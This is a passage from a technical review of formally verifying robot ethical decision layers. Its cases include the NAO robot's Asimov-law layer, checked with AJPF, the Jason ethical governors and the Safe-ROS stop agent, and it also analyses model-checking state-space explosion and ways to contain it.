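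Like the agent, the monitor relies on reports about the world and can't observe it directly. If the sensors miss a person beside the runway, the agent receives an ordinary sequence of percepts that contains no person. The specification permits this sequence, so the monitor flags no violation. Detecting the error would take a second source of information, such as another sensor whose reports the specification requires to agree with the first.

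Assumptions about what will happen *eventually* are also difficult to monitor. If the specification states only that the timer will go off at some point, the monitor can never report a violation, since the timer might still go off later. The developer would have to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as ten seconds. The monitor could then report a failed timer, but the specification would also have to represent the passage of time.

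## Checking an ethical layer on a humanoid robot

In 2019, Bremner and colleagues gave a NAO, a small humanoid robot, an ethical layer and had it head off a second NAO that was walking towards danger. They also wrote software that turns the layer's decision code into a model AJPF can run. This brought the checked program closer to the one on the robot than in the e-puck work, where the code had been rewritten by hand. They believe the result is the first formally verified ethical robot, though they note in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario.

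### Proposing as well as vetoing

A typical robot controller works at three levels. The top level picks a goal, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as walking to the fridge and opening the door, and the bottom level turns each task into movements. Bremner and colleagues put the ethical layer between the middle and bottom levels. The controller sends it the tasks under consideration, and the layer returns the most ethical one for the robot to carry out. Dennis calls such designs *constraint-based*, because an ethical subsystem guides or restricts everything else. In a *global* design, every decision would count as an ethical one.

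Arkin's governor occupied a similar position but could only judge what the controller proposed, which isn't enough to fulfil a duty to rescue people. If the controller proposes two destinations and neither would bring the robot near a person in danger, the governor can veto both, but the person will still walk on. The e-pucks avoided this problem because their controller proposed every square of a grid laid over the arena. Bremner and colleagues object that few environments are so easy to divide up and that simulating so many options takes too long. Changing the controller to suit the ethical layer also makes it harder to test the layer separately.

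Their layer has four modules. The simulation module predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human. It assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. To guess the human's destination, it extends their direction of travel and picks the object nearest to that line. For each task, it then reports five numbers:

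- how close the human gets to danger
- how close the robot gets to danger
- how far the robot ends up from its objective
- how far the robot walks
- how long the robot waits at the meeting point before the human arrives

The decision module, a BDI agent, reads these numbers. If every task from the controller would bring the human too close to danger, the agent adds a belief that it needs more tasks, and a rule then calls the planner module. The planner proposes three points on the human's predicted path: the earliest one the robot can reach in time and two further along. The simulator scores these too, and the agent chooses from the whole set. The last module, an "ethical black box", logs the positions, the scores, the agent's beliefs and the comparisons behind each choice, so an investigator can reconstruct the decision later.

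The layer repeats this cycle about once a second. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that its planner works only in situations like this one, because it relies on a rule of thumb about getting in someone's way.

### Asimov's laws with thresholds

To test the layer, Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story, as the code of ethics. The first law says that a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Under the second, it must obey humans unless this conflicts with the first law. Under the third, it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. The laws are well known and have a clear order, but the researchers don't recommend them. The laws give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

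The agent compares tasks two at a time, first by how far each keeps the human from danger. If the tasks tie, it compares how close each brings the robot to the objective a human has ordered it to reach, and if they tie again, how far each keeps the robot from danger. This is a *lexicographic* comparison, like ordering words in a dictionary by their first letter, then their second, and so on.

Measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so each comparison has a threshold. Two tasks tie on human danger if both keep the human further away than the threshold. Otherwise, the task that keeps the human further away is better.

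Suppose a person is walking towards a dangerous object after ordering the robot to go somewhere else. The thresholds, invented for this example, are 1.5 metres for human danger and 0.5 metres for the objective.

| Task | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from objective | Robot's distance from danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the order | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| Intercept early | 1.8 m | 1.4 m | 1.3 m |
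| Intercept late | 1.2 m | 0.9 m | 0.7 m |

The robot intercepts early, since no other task keeps the person more than 1.5 metres from danger. If a developer lowers that threshold to 1 metre, both interceptions are safe enough for the human, so the agent compares their distances from the objective. Neither reaches it, but the late interception gets the robot half a metre closer, so the robot intercepts late. This leaves the person 60 centimetres closer to danger.

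The order of the laws is the same in both cases, so setting the thresholds is an ethical decision. Bremner and colleagues accept this but point out that a clearly labelled threshold can at least be inspected. An earlier version of the system, by Vanderelst and Winfield, combined all the scores into a single number, which made its decisions harder to understand and check.

Thresholds also soften the strict precedence that the 2015 consequence engine gave to human safety. Here the robot can consider its own safety once the human is safe enough. Below the threshold, human safety still takes strict precedence, so the robot would choose to be destroyed if that kept the human 1.21 metres from danger instead of 1.20.

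If two tasks tie under all three laws, the agent chooses between them using one of two supplementary rules. When the human is far from danger, it prefers the task that gives the robot a longer wait at the meeting point, which leaves a margin for error in the predictions. When the human is close to danger, it prefers the task with the shorter walk, because a NAO may fall over on the way.

### Five trials in an arena

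The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two objects, one designated dangerous and the other safe. A NAO without an ethical layer played the human. Four cameras tracked both robots and supplied their positions. In the first four trials, the supplementary rules were off and both danger thresholds were 1.5 metres.

| Trial | The "human" | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
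| Self-preservation | Stood still | The dangerous object, not by order | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | Stood still | The dangerous object, by order | Went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | Walked towards danger | The safe object, not by order | Intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue against orders | Walked towards danger | The dangerous object, by order | Intercepted the human, then went to the dangerous object |
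| Rescue with supplementary rules | Walked towards danger | The safe object, not by order | Intercepted the human nearer to danger, then went to the safe object |

In the rescue trial, the agent compared five tasks. Walking to either object or to the last of the three interception points would have let the human get too close to danger. Walking to either of the two earlier points would have kept the human safe but put the robot within its own danger threshold. The agent chose the earliest point because it kept the robot further from danger.

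The simulator slightly misjudged how long the robots would take, so the rescuer approached the human from the side instead of waiting in its path. The interception still worked because the layer kept replanning.

For the last trial, Bremner and colleagues turned on the supplementary rules and lowered both danger thresholds to 1 metre, because the small arena left the rules too little room to operate. The two earlier interception points now tied on both human and robot danger, and the agent chose the later one because it allowed a longer wait. The supplementary rule affected this choice, but it did not move the interception closer to danger on its own, since under the old thresholds the robot's own safety would have determined the choice first.

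All five outcomes are what the laws require. But the paper reports only one run of each trial, described as representative of several, and gives no success rate. The NAO never had to choose between two humans, as the e-pucks did. The human in its trials walked at about 2 centimetres per second, half the rescuer's speed and far slower than people normally walk.

The trials also simplify what happens after the human stops. The simulator can't infer a destination for a stationary human, so the robot treats the human as safe and continues on its way. A real person might set off again as soon as the path was clear, and the robot would have to come back.

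### From Python to a model

The decision module is written in Python, which many roboticists already use. Dennis and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that consequence engines might move towards BDI languages, but few roboticists know any, and combining two languages on one robot can introduce new errors. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote BDIPython, a library that adds beliefs, goals and rules to ordinary Python. Each rule has a guard function and a body function, and the agent runs the first rule whose guard is true.

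One special kind of guard selects the best of several options using a comparison function that the programmer supplies. In outline, the robot's function looks like this:

```
def better(t1, t2):
    if safer_for_human(t1, t2):
        return True
    if same_for_human(t1, t2) and nearer_objective(t1, t2):
        return True
    ...
```

Further conditions cover the robot's safety and the supplementary rule. The agent selects a task only if it is better than every other task.

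To check this agent, a parser converts its beliefs and rules into the Java data structures of the Agent Infrastructure Layer. A Java version of BDIPython's reasoning cycle then runs them, and AJPF explores the result. The parser can't handle arbitrary Python, so the programmer has to keep to certain forms:

- A rule's body may contain only a plain sequence of steps, with no loops or "if" statements.
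- A guard may use only the library's tests for beliefs and goals, joined by "and", "or" and "not", plus a comparison function.
- A comparison function must be a series of "if" statements like the ones above.

The parser does not translate the calculations inside the conditions. Instead, the verification environment supplies the truth value of `safer_for_human(t1, t2)`. For each of the three laws, AJPF checks three cases: one task is better, the other is better, or they tie. The model excludes the simulator, the distances and the thresholds, so in the invented example, AJPF's result would be the same whether the threshold was 1.5 metres or 1 metre.

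Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a check of the code on the robot. AJPF runs a Java model of part of a Python program. Python has no official formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each construct does), so the researchers had to impose their own on the model. If the parser or the Java reasoning cycle behaves differently from the Python original, the proof may not hold for the Python program. They also point out that the method has the slowness of program model checking without the benefit of checking the real program. For full assurance, they recommend building a model checker for Python or adapting AJPF to Jython, a version of Python that runs on the Java virtual machine.

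The automatic translation is still an advance on the e-puck work. If a developer reorders the robot's "if" statements, the parser can produce a matching model at once, whereas a developer with a handwritten model would have to remember to update it.

### The three laws as formulas

Bremner and colleagues checked one formula for each law. The formulas use three comparisons. Write *t1* ≺hd *t2* if task *t1* is better than *t2* for the human's distance from danger, and use ≺ro in the same way for the robot's distance from its objective and ≺rd for its distance from danger. The decision rule then selects *t1* over *t2* if one of these holds:

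1. *t1* ≺hd *t2*.
2. They tie on hd, and *t1* ≺ro *t2*.
3. They tie on hd and ro, and *t1* ≺rd *t2*.
4. They tie on all three, and the supplementary rule favours *t1*.

The formula for each law follows from this list. If the agent selects *t1*, *t2* can't be better for the human, because none of the four cases allows it. If *t2* is nearer the objective, only the first case remains, so *t1* must be better for the human. If *t2* is safer for the robot, only the first two cases remain, so *t1* must be better for the human or nearer the objective.

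The table compares these formulas with the printed ones. It leaves out the "always" at the start of each formula and the operator P around each comparison, and sel(*t1*) stands for the belief that *t1* is the selected task.

| Law | Formula that follows from the rule | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Protect humans | sel(*t1*) → ¬(*t2* ≺hd *t1*) | sel(*t1*) → ¬(*t1* ≺hd *t2*) |
| Obey | sel(*t1*) ∧ (*t2* ≺ro *t1*) → (*t1* ≺hd *t2*) | The same |
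| Protect itself | sel(*t1*) ∧ (*t2* ≺rd *t1*) → (*t1* ≺hd *t2*) ∨ (*t1* ≺ro *t2*) | sel(*t1*) ∧ (*t2* ≺hd *t1*) → (*t1* ≺ro *t2*) ∨ (*t1* ≺rd *t2*) |

The printed formula for protecting humans is backwards. It forbids the agent to select a task that is better for the human than the alternative, so every rescue would violate it. The printed formula for self-protection swaps human danger and robot danger. It would allow the robot to endanger a human if doing so brought the robot closer to its objective or kept it safer. In both cases, the paper's prose explanation agrees with the middle column.

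The symbol ≺ may cause part of the confusion. The text and the decision rule use it to mean "better than", but its formal definition makes it mean "worse than". Under that definition, the printed formula for protecting humans becomes correct but the one for obedience becomes wrong, so no single reading makes all three formulas correct. Combined with the decision rule, the formal definition would also make the robot choose the task that left the human *closest* to danger.

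AJPF could not have caught such a reversal in the robot's own code, because the environment supplies the results of the comparisons without calculating them. The trials could have caught it, because a robot with its comparisons reversed would not have intercepted anyone. The mistake is therefore probably only in the paper.

Bremner and colleagues report that AJPF verified all three properties, which can't be true of the printed formulas if the agent follows the printed rule. On some branch, the environment indicates that *t1* is better for the human, the agent selects *t1*, and the formula for protecting humans fails. The most likely explanation is that AJPF checked correct versions and someone introduced the errors when typing up the formulas.

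The formulas printed in the paper refer to the agent's `current_plan`, but the printed rules record the choice as `current_task`. If the actual files had the same mismatch, the agent would never hold the belief in the formulas, and all three formulas would pass whatever the agent did. The mismatch is probably just a change of wording in the paper, which also calls the tasks "plans" when it reports the results. The researchers archived their code, so a reader could check.

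The three corrected formulas are stronger than the four for the intruder scenario, which compared only each plan's gravest violation. Together, they rule out every case in which another task would be better under the three laws. They don't cover the supplementary rules, which would need their own formulas. For example, one could require the robot to select the task with the shorter walk when two tasks tie on everything else and the human is close to danger.

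The check also covered less than the robot does. Bremner and colleagues checked the version of the decision module that applies when a human has given an order, with the supplementary rules included. None of the five trials used that combination, because the supplementary rules were off in both trials with an order. The check took under a minute for each property with two tasks and about three days with three. They argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue trials the agent compared those with the controller's two tasks. They did not run AJPF on five tasks, but the result should extend to five because the formulas compare only two tasks at a time, and a task that beats all its rivals beats any one of them.

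They also checked whether the agent eventually selects a task. This check failed at first because the environment could supply circular comparisons, which leave BDIPython with no best task to select. They removed these by assuming transitivity, both for the individual comparisons and for the agent's overall ranking of tasks. The overall ranking is part of the agent's own code, so they assumed something that the check could have tested.

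Their informal proof supports the assumption, which is nearly always true. If all distances beyond a threshold count as equal, the comparisons can't form a circle. The exception is a distance exactly equal to the threshold. The printed definition uses only "less than" and "greater than", so such a distance ties with every other, and a circle becomes possible. Real measurements would hardly ever equal the threshold exactly, and counting a distance equal to the threshold as safe would remove the problem.

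### Several sources of evidence

The NAO's simulator assumes that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. A real person might know, have a reason to approach one anyway, and not welcome a robot that kept stepping into their path. Dennis and Fisher give the example of smoking at home, which people have a right to do. A home robot would have to find out whether the owner knows the risks before deciding whether to intervene, and if they do, it might leave them alone from then on.

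Simulation can predict a collision, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an action would infringe someone's autonomy or whether relatives and health workers should share news about a patient with each other. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose several *evidential reasoners*, each responsible for one ethical consideration, such as safety, privacy or politeness. Each assesses the available options using whatever method suits it and passes the results to an *ethical arbiter*, which chooses between them. In the NAO, the simulator is the only evidential reasoner and the decision module is the arbiter.

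This division would let a developer model-check the arbiter's rules and test each reasoner's accuracy separately. However, Dennis and Fisher's 2018 paper presents only a design, which they had not built or verified.

*Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem* (Cardoso, Ene and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea in Jason, a popular BDI language, with one reasoner for safety and another for human autonomy. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) presents a general version. The arbiter and each reasoner are separate agents. An execution agent requests an action from the reasoners, each reasoner sends one suggestion to the arbiter, and the arbiter sends its choice back for the execution agent to carry out.

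In one simulation, a robot accompanies a person around a grid with some radioactive squares. When the person is about to step into a highly radioactive square and the robot is close by, the safety reasoner suggests a warning with a score of 3. If the robot has been next to the person for more than three steps in a row, the person counts as annoyed, and the autonomy reasoner suggests moving away, also with a score of 3. The arbiter multiplies safety scores by 1.2, so it chooses the warning, which scores 3.6, over moving away, which scores 3.

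The multiplier matters here because the arbiter replaces its current choice only if another suggestion scores higher. With equal weights, it would keep whichever suggestion it examined first, so whether the person received a warning could depend on the order of two messages.

Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps with each of several weightings. The person entered more radioactive squares when autonomy had more weight. Increasing the weight on safety annoyed the person more without reducing their exposure, because the governor was already choosing the warnings. These results could help a developer choose the weights, but they come from simulation, and the researchers did not formally verify the governor. A model checker would be well suited to finding a problem like the tie because it can try every order of messages.

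The Jason arbiter also has less information than the NAO's decision module, which compares every task on every measure. Each reasoner sends only its top-ranked action, so the arbiter has no data on how dangerous the autonomy reasoner's suggestion is. It also cannot choose a compromise that both reasoners rank second, such as warning the person from further away.

### An agent that can only stop the robot

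Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, separate the decision more sharply. Their robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. Its navigation software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot programs, and relies on probabilistic methods that nobody has verified. A separate Gwendolen agent watches for obstacles. It has a single plan:

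```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

When the agent perceives that an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop signal and records that the robot has stopped. A small program called the orchestrator normally passes the navigation software's speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop signal it replaces them with a speed of zero.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the two parts with different tools. They used AJPF to check that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The original requirement was that the robot stop *immediately* when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, but AJPF's property language can't express deadlines. The agent's belief also doesn't guarantee that the robot has stopped, because the agent adds it after sending the signal, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped.

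The verification environment as printed also raises doubt, because it supplies the percept "stopped" at random but never "too close". The agent would therefore never believe it was too close, and the property would hold even if the agent had no plan. An environment that also supplied "too close" at random could trigger the plan.

For the orchestrator, the researchers rewrote the program's core logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that it outputs zero speed while a stop request is in force and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The program on the robot is in Python, so this proof, too, is about a model. In the model, a stop request lasts until a message cancels it. On the robot, according to the paper, normal driving resumes once the stop signals cease, and the printed agent code never sends a cancellation. The proof therefore doesn't establish when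 the robot may start moving again.

The researchers also tested some of what the proofs left out. In simulation, the agent had to stop the robot several times, even after they had adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

The Safe-ROS agent makes no ethical comparison, and Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. Its single plan, like Arkin's veto, assumes that doing nothing is safe. The researchers note that this may be false if the robot stops somewhere hazardous, and they plan to have the agent guide the robot back to a door. The agent would then need a route that doesn't depend on the unverified navigation software, perhaps from waypoints stored in the safety system.

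## Why the state space explodes and how to contain it

When the NAO's ethical layer had to choose between three tasks instead of two, checking it took days instead of under a minute. Bremner and colleagues ran AJPF on an iMac with 8 GB of memory and got these results for the formulas that represent Asimov's laws:

| Tasks | Environment | States | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Unconstrained | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
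| Three | Unconstrained | Unknown | Abandoned after a week |
| Three | Constrained | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The growth comes from the comparisons between tasks. For each pair, the environment supplies one of three results under each of the three laws, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. It also indicates which task has the shorter walk and which has the longer wait, never with a tie, so each pair has 27 × 2 × 2 = 108 possible results. The agent also may or may not believe that the human is close to danger, which doubles the total.

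With *n* tasks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the environment can supply at most 2 × 108^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2) combinations. This bound follows from Bremner and colleagues' description, though they don't count the combinations themselves.

| Tasks | Pairs | Input combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 216 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,519,424 |
| 4 | 6 | About 3.2 trillion |
| 5 | 10 | About 4.3 × 10²⁰ |

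The robot compared five tasks in the rescue trials. A checker that tested a million combinations per second would need about 14 million years to test every combination.

These are counts of inputs, not of states. The agent passes through several states while processing each combination, and AJPF merges identical states. The two-task model had about 5.5 states per combination. At that ratio, the abandoned run would have had about 14 million states, and at the speed of the later three-task runs it would have taken more than three weeks.

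### Choices with no winner

The formulas for Asimov's laws apply only when the agent has selected a task, so an agent that never selected one would satisfy them all. Bremner and colleagues therefore also checked that the agent eventually selects one of the three tasks. That check soon failed on circular comparisons, where task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, so no task beats all the others.

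Such circles are common in an unconstrained environment. Half of the 108 results for each pair favour one task and half favour the other, so the winners of the three pairs form eight equally frequent patterns. Two of the eight are circles, one in each direction. The agent therefore has no best task in a quarter of all combinations, or about 630,000. AJPF needed to find only one of these to refute the property, but would have had to cover every combination to prove it. An unconstrained environment can be worth trying even when the full search would never finish, because a fault may turn up early.

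Three tasks are also enough for this property. Because every pair has a clear winner, any circle among more than three tasks contains a circle of three. So if no three tasks ever form a circle, there is a best task however many the robot considers.

To remove the circles, Bremner and colleagues first assumed that each comparison was transitive. For three tasks, this leaves 19 of the 27 possible patterns for each comparison that allows ties, and 6 of the 8 for each of the walk and wait comparisons. The number of combinations falls to at most 2 × 19³ × 6² = 493,848, about a fifth of the original figure.

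That assumption still allows some circles. Suppose task 1 is safer for the human than task 2, and task 3 ties with both. For the robot's objective, task 2 is best and task 1 is worst. Each comparison is transitive, but in the overall ranking task 1 beats task 2 on human safety, while task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1 on the objective. Bremner and colleagues therefore also assumed that the overall ranking was transitive. AJPF then proved the selection property in about three days.

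The robot's real comparisons could not produce this example. Unless their distances happen to be equal, two tasks tie only if both pass the threshold. If task 1 beats task 2, then task 2 has not passed the threshold, so task 3 can't tie with it. Only ten patterns are possible for three tasks: six strict orders, three in which two tasks tie for best, and one in which all three tie.

An environment limited to those ten patterns would supply at most 2 × 10³ × 6² = 72,000 combinations, 35 times fewer than the unconstrained environment. It would also make the second assumption unnecessary, so AJPF would test the agent's ranking instead of assuming it. The proof would then depend on the comparison functions producing only those patterns, which the developers would have to establish separately.

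### The cost of a single state

In the constrained runs, AJPF explored only about seven states per second. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that, to get from one state to the next, AJPF has to execute all the Java instructions the interpreter uses to carry out that part of the agent's reasoning. It runs them on Java PathFinder's modified virtual machine, which is much slower than an ordinary one.

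Most of AJPF's running time goes to building a graph of the program's states rather than checking the temporal logic formula against it. AJPF numbers each Java state and records which of the beliefs and other facts in the formula are true there. The algorithm that tests the formula runs on this compact graph in the ordinary virtual machine.

A checker that works on an abstract model avoids this step. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL*, one property that took 9 hours to check in AJPF took 65 seconds in SPIN, which is about 500 times faster. *TraceFix* (2026) reports that every check of its protocols for coordinating several agents finished within a minute. The largest model had seven agents and 7.7 million states, so it was checked at a rate of at least 128,000 states per second. The figures aren't directly comparable with the NAO's, because a state in an abstract model contains far less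 information than the state of a running Java program.

An exhaustive search has to visit every state, so a large enough model would take longer to check. *TraceFix* concludes that checking time does not track the number of states, which is true only in a limited sense. Half of its checks took less than a second, and at that scale fixed overhead, such as starting the program, can hide differences in search time.

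Careful programming can reduce the number of states that AJPF visits. For example, the interpreter must store sets of beliefs in a standard order. Otherwise, AJPF would treat the same three beliefs, stored in six different orders, as six different states. Java PathFinder also uses *partial order reduction*, which skips alternative orderings of steps when the order makes no difference.

The check takes place before the robot goes into service, so it doesn't slow the agent down in operation, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out. A developer can wait three days for a final result, but waits that long make it harder to work on the rules, because each change requires a new search.

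### Plans, contexts and agents

The check of the Ethan agent in the intruder scenario explored only 54 states, largely because the stand-in planner always gave the same answers. If the environment could instead attach any combination of the four concerns to each of the planner's three plans, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets of annotations. A fourth plan would raise this to 65,536. The consequence engine also had to handle 65,536 combinations, from four actions with four possible outcomes each. Either a fifth action or a fifth outcome would have raised the number to 1,048,576.

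Contexts multiply the cases in a similar way. If ten contexts can each be active or inactive, there are 1,024 combinations. The combination can also change from one turn to the next, which gives over a million possible changes before counting the agent's beliefs and actions.

With several agents, the checker may have to consider every combination of their states. Two independent agents with 1,192 states each could have 1,420,864 combined states. The agents can also take their steps in different orders.

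*Model Checking of vGOAL* measured this kind of growth in a warehouse where three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. A fourth agent allocates locations so that the robots don't collide. The program is written in vGOAL, an extension of GOAL for specifying safe decisions. A translator uses vGOAL's interpreter to build a model for the model checker NuSMV.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the model | Time to check two properties |
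|---|---|---|---|
| One, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Two, all from the same station | 8,484 | 18 minutes | 28 seconds |
| Three, each robot keeping to one station | 22,652 | 1 hour 47 minutes | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Three, each robot using both stations | 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes |

The last two rows have the same number of deliveries, but having each robot switch between stations doubled the number of states and almost quadrupled the building time. Building the model also takes far longer than checking it, as with AJPF, even though this method doesn't use Java PathFinder.

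The vGOAL researchers propose a shortcut for finding faults. They first check each robot alone, with repeated deliveries removed, because a repeat leads to no new states. They then check the whole team with only one delivery per robot. With two kinds of delivery and three robots, this requires eight small checks of the team instead of one large one. Any failed check means the program has a fault, but a program that passes them all might still have one that appears only when several robots carry out longer sequences together.

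### Leaving out the arena

The NAO check would have been infeasible if the model had included the robots' positions. To the nearest centimetre, each robot could be in about 75,000 positions in the 3 by 2.5 metre arena, so two robots could be in about 5.6 billion combinations. Including the directions they face and the tasks under consideration would increase that number further. Bremner and colleagues checked only the decision module, which left 216 combinations of inputs for two tasks.

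This approach also keeps components that are hard to verify out of the search. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that symbolic programs, such as BDI agents, are often easier to understand and verify than learned ones, which usually scale better. A robot can combine a learned vision system with a symbolic decision module. When the model checker checks the decision module, it represents the vision system only by the facts that system might report.

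The drawback, as with the consequence engine, is that the proof covers decisions and not their effects. Physically impossible inputs also add unnecessary states to the search and cause false alarms.

### Building the model once

AJPF normally rebuilds its model for each formula. In the constrained three-task checks of the NAO, it built the same 1,708,076-state model three times, which took 213 hours in total. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe a way to avoid this, which they call two-stage verification. AJPF builds the graph once and exports it to another model checker, which tests the formulas.

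For SPIN, the translation is simple. Each numbered state becomes a labelled point in a Promela program, with a list of the facts true there and jumps to the states that can follow it. The researchers tested the method on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites and waits for their replies. The first formula required that the agent never believe something bad had happened. Each later formula added a condition, for example that if the agent tells a satellite its position, the agent eventually believes the satellite is holding that position.

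| Formula | AJPF alone | AJPF building the model for export | SPIN checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Exporting the model saves almost nothing when checking a single formula. AJPF could not check the sixth formula because it ran out of a type of working memory before the search began, but SPIN checked it easily.

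The gain comes from reusing the model. AJPF alone needed about 80 minutes for the first five formulas. The model for the sixth formula records every fact that the other five mention, so a developer could build that model once and have SPIN check all six formulas in a little over 23 minutes. For the NAO, exporting the model once could have saved about six of the nine days, if the second checker could handle it. Exporting would not have helped the abandoned run, which never finished building a model.

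Dennis and colleagues also exported models to the probabilistic checker PRISM. They wrote a Java class for choices whose options have stated probabilities. In an ordinary run, the program picks one option at random, while AJPF explores every option and labels each branch with its probability. Without this class, AJPF would have to branch on the random number, which has 2⁶⁴ possible values.

In one example, an aircraft agent relies on a sensor that detects an approaching aircraft 90 per cent of the time. As expected, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the agent would take evasive action when needed. In larger versions of the program, the time AJPF took to build the model rose to 19 seconds for 408 states, while PRISM took about 1.3 seconds for every model.

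Exporting has disadvantages too. When AJPF checks that something eventually happens, it can stop exploring a branch as soon as the event occurs, but a model intended for several formulas has to include the rest of the branch. For the largest aircraft program, AJPF alone explored 343 states in 13 seconds for a similar formula without probabilities. A certifier would also have to examine two tools and the translation between them. But SPIN has had decades of use, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that there is less assurance that AJPF's own algorithm for testing formulas is correct.

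### Checking agents separately

When a system has several agents, developers may be able to avoid building the combined model. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and colleagues propose checking each agent separately and then combining the results by logical deduction. This is called *assume-guarantee* reasoning because the developer proves what each agent guarantees under stated assumptions about the others.

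Consider an aircraft agent that needs clearance from an air traffic control agent before it takes off. A developer could check two properties:

1. If air traffic control eventually grants every request, the aircraft eventually takes off.
2. Air traffic control eventually grants every request.

Together, these two properties imply that the aircraft eventually takes off. AJPF checks the first without running the air traffic control program, and the second without running the aircraft program. If each agent had 1,192 states, the two checks would cover 2,384 states instead of up to 1.4 million. In practice, an agent may have more states when checked alone than when run with the other agent, because the environment has to supply every message the other agent might send.

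Someone also has to find suitable assumptions and make sure they don't depend on one another. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and each is guaranteed to go through eventually if the other does. Both pass their checks, but they could still wait for each other forever.

Separate proofs of a system's components must be combined to verify the whole system. In the Safe-ROS project, Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify the safety agent and Dafny to verify the orchestrator that controls the wheels. Neither proof covers the delivery of the stop signal from one program to the other. The researchers list the lack of compositional guarantees as a limit on what they can claim about the whole robot's safety.

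### Other checkers for BDI programs

A developer who doesn't need AJPF's range of languages may be able to use a faster tool. *Model Checking of vGOAL* describes a checker for GOAL that uses the language's interpreter to generate a program's next states and then searches them, without running everything on Java PathFinder. In tests on block-stacking problems, it was faster than both AJPF and a checker based on the Maude language. However, its developers tested it only on single agents, and it has no techniques for reducing the number of states.

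Brahms is a language for modelling how people and machines work together. Dennis, Fisher and Webster report that Hunter and colleagues built a Brahms simulator in Java, used Java PathFinder to explore its runs, and exported the result to SPIN. Hunter's team tried the method on examples from air traffic control and healthcare. Their work inspired AJPF's own export, but the Brahms tool doesn't deal directly with beliefs and intentions, so it is less suitable for checking why an agent made a choice.

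Another approach starts with the mathematical definition of an agent language. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) translates the rules of CAN, a BDI language, into *bigraphs*, structures that represent how things are nested and linked. The tool BigraphER applies the rules and exports all the resulting states to a checker such as PRISM. One example property is that if the agent believes a vehicle has parked, it eventually adds the event to its desires so that it can draw a person's attention to it. This method checks how the program should run under the language definition, so it could miss a mistake in the interpreter on the real machine.

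Another option is to simplify the agent language. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents LISA, the Limited Instruction Set Agent, whose simpler structure lets a tool automatically generate a PRISM model of the agent and its environment. The agent can also use the model while running to predict the results of different strategies and choose between them, so a check that takes three days would be too slow.

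*Symbolic* checkers reduce the work of checking large models by handling sets of states together. They may be able to describe a million states with one compact formula instead of listing them all. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on behavioural programs, which consist of components that request or block events. One symbolic method was very fast when there were few events, but its running time rose sharply as their number grew. The same problem could also arise in BDI programs, since a complicated set of states may have no compact formula.

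*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) presents a logic for checking whether a group of agents with given plans and goals *could* achieve something, whatever the other agents do. AJPF's property language can't express this question. In the paper's example, an agent competes with an opponent to collect gold and take it to a depot. The agent can win if it has plans for moving, picking up gold and depositing it, but without the plans for picking it up, it may lose. A developer could use such a logic to find out whether a rescue robot lacks a plan it needs. But each plan in this framework contains only one action, so most Gwendolen plans would have to be broken up first.

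### Proof without a search

Theorem proving avoids searching the state space. The developer proves a general statement from the program's rules, and software checks each step. In a small example from Safe-ROS, the Dafny model of the orchestrator represents speeds as whole numbers with no upper limit, so no search could try them all. Dafny could still prove that the output is zero whenever a stop request is in force, because the argument is the same for every speed.

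Researchers have also formalised part of GOAL in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Another method, GDT4MAS, represents an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and subgoals, and generates statements that a theorem prover must prove. Its developers have applied it to ethical properties of agents. For an agent like the NAO's, a general proof could cover any number of tasks. However, a person often has to guide the proof, and a failed attempt may not produce a counterexample, so it can be hard to tell whether the property is false or the prover needs more guidance.

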